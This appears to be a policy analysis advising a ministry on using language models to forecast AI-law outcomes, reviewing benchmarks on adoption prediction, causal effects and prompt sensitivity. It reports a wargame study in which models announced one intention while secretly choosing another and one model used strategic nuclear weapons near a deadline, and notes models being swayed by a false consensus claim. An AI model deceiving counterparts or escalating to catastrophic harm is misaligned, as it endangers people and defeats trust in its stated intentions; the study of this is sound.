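The score for predicting adoption is the average of a model's accuracy on policies that passed and its accuracy on those that failed, so guessing would score 0.5. A model given only the bill scored 0.80, and adding earlier events raised this to 0.89. But a simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from patterns in which legislatures usually pass their AI bills.

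The score for predicting help or harm runs from 0 to 1 and weights both answers equally. One model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77. When separate AI agents each spoke for one actor, the score fell to 0.65, and three rounds of discussion raised it only to 0.70. A simulated debate can therefore predict less well than a single answer, even if it looks more realistic.

Models were worse at identifying who would be affected. Without extra training, the best approach scored 0.39. Using a separate agent for each actor scored even lower, because the agents too often labelled their own actor as affected. Training a small model on past cases raised the score to 0.62. The ministry could use a model's list of affected groups to look for groups it had overlooked, but not to decide whom to leave out.

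Some models' training data may have included the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Le and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, as their main model. They also recorded 68 predictions about measures still pending, which they plan to check after the US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. That check will be a cleaner test of how well models predict whether measures are adopted, though not of how well they predict the measures' effects.

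The ministry also can't use the benchmark to fill in its regret table. The benchmark's questions are about whether a licensing law would help or harm developers, while the table requires figures for how much harm the law would prevent. Those figures can differ greatly between two laws that both help the public.

### Policies whose effects researchers have measured

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests cause and effect more closely. It covers 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had estimated with experiments or similar methods. Four models answered questions about each policy in five wordings, ten times per wording, for a total of 8,000 trials.

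The models got 98.7% of yes-or-no questions right, but 69.3% of questions about whether an outcome would increase, decrease or stay the same. GPT-5.2 got 94% of the latter right and GPT-4.1 got 52%.

The wording mattered as much as the model:

| Wording | Accuracy with three possible answers |
|---|---|
| Structured list of causes and confounders | 94% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93% |
| Plain question | 72% |
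| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% |
| False claim that analysts agree the policy had no effect | 34% |

Guessing would give 33%. An official who mentions in her prompt that colleagues doubt the licensing law could change the model's answer without giving it any evidence.

One of the hardest cases was a fine for parents who collected their children late from daycare. The fine made parents late more often, because they began to treat lateness as something they could pay for. Only 39% of answers were right. The ministry's liability draft carries a similar risk if developers begin to treat damages as a business expense, and a model that failed to predict the effect of the fine might also fail to predict this.

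He argues that models struggle when results contradict intuition. The evidence is mixed. Accuracy on the three-answer questions was almost the same for obvious results (68%) as for counter-intuitive ones (69%), but step-by-step reasoning added 27 points on obvious cases and only 14 on counter-intuitive ones.

Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-answer questions only from 69% to 72%, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. Asking several models is better, but their answers aren't fully independent. All four did badly on some of the same cases, and they may have learned the same assumptions from similar texts.

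Even GPT-5.2's 94% may not carry over to a new AI law. The test used well-known studies that the models had probably seen in training. The models did no better on more frequently cited studies, which suggests they did more than reproduce memorized results, but no published study yet measures the effect of licensing AI developers.

### Language models as players

Language models can also replace human players. Detecting a small difference between two laws could take 196 sessions, which is far more than most organisers can run with people but feasible with software. However, 196 sessions with one model mostly show how that model behaves, in the same way that asking it a question repeatedly mostly reproduces its mistakes.

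*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a set date. Six games is a small sample, and the crises also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an organiser who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline could have missed how aggressive it can be.

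No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Human leaders sometimes do, so a government that tested a crisis policy only on these models might conclude that concessions never happen. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found that earlier models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Instructions can matter just as much. In one of Le and colleagues' simulations, 13 AI agents represented governments and companies affected by American controls on chip exports. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The instructions could therefore determine whether an exercise finds that a treaty is possible.

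If the ministry uses models to compare its drafts, it should have every model play under both laws, with the same instructions phrased in several ways. It should report each model's results separately before averaging them. Some sessions with human players under the same rules would show whether the models hide training runs or seek exemptions about as often as people do.

### Which tasks the evidence supports

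Language models are useful for producing material that people then check. They can write the same story with and without a law, suggest ways around a licence, or list groups that officials may have forgotten. A mistake at this stage does little harm if someone reads the output carefully.

The ministry could use a language model to predict the direction of a policy's effect, but it should test the model first. The test could use ten policies whose measured effects were published after the model's training ended, described in the wording the ministry plans to use for its own drafts. With three possible answers, random guessing would get at least seven right only about 2% of the time. The model should also beat a simple rule such as always answering "decrease", just as a model that predicts adoption should beat one that uses only the jurisdiction.

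None of these studies tests whether a panel or a model can correctly identify which of two new AI laws would prevent more harm. The ministry can still make the question easier for its experts. In its first regret table, licensing beat liability unless harm under licensing in the fast world rose above 65. Each expert can therefore estimate how likely that harm is to exceed 65, rather than its exact value, and explain why. The ministry can then look for evidence on the reasons they disagree about.
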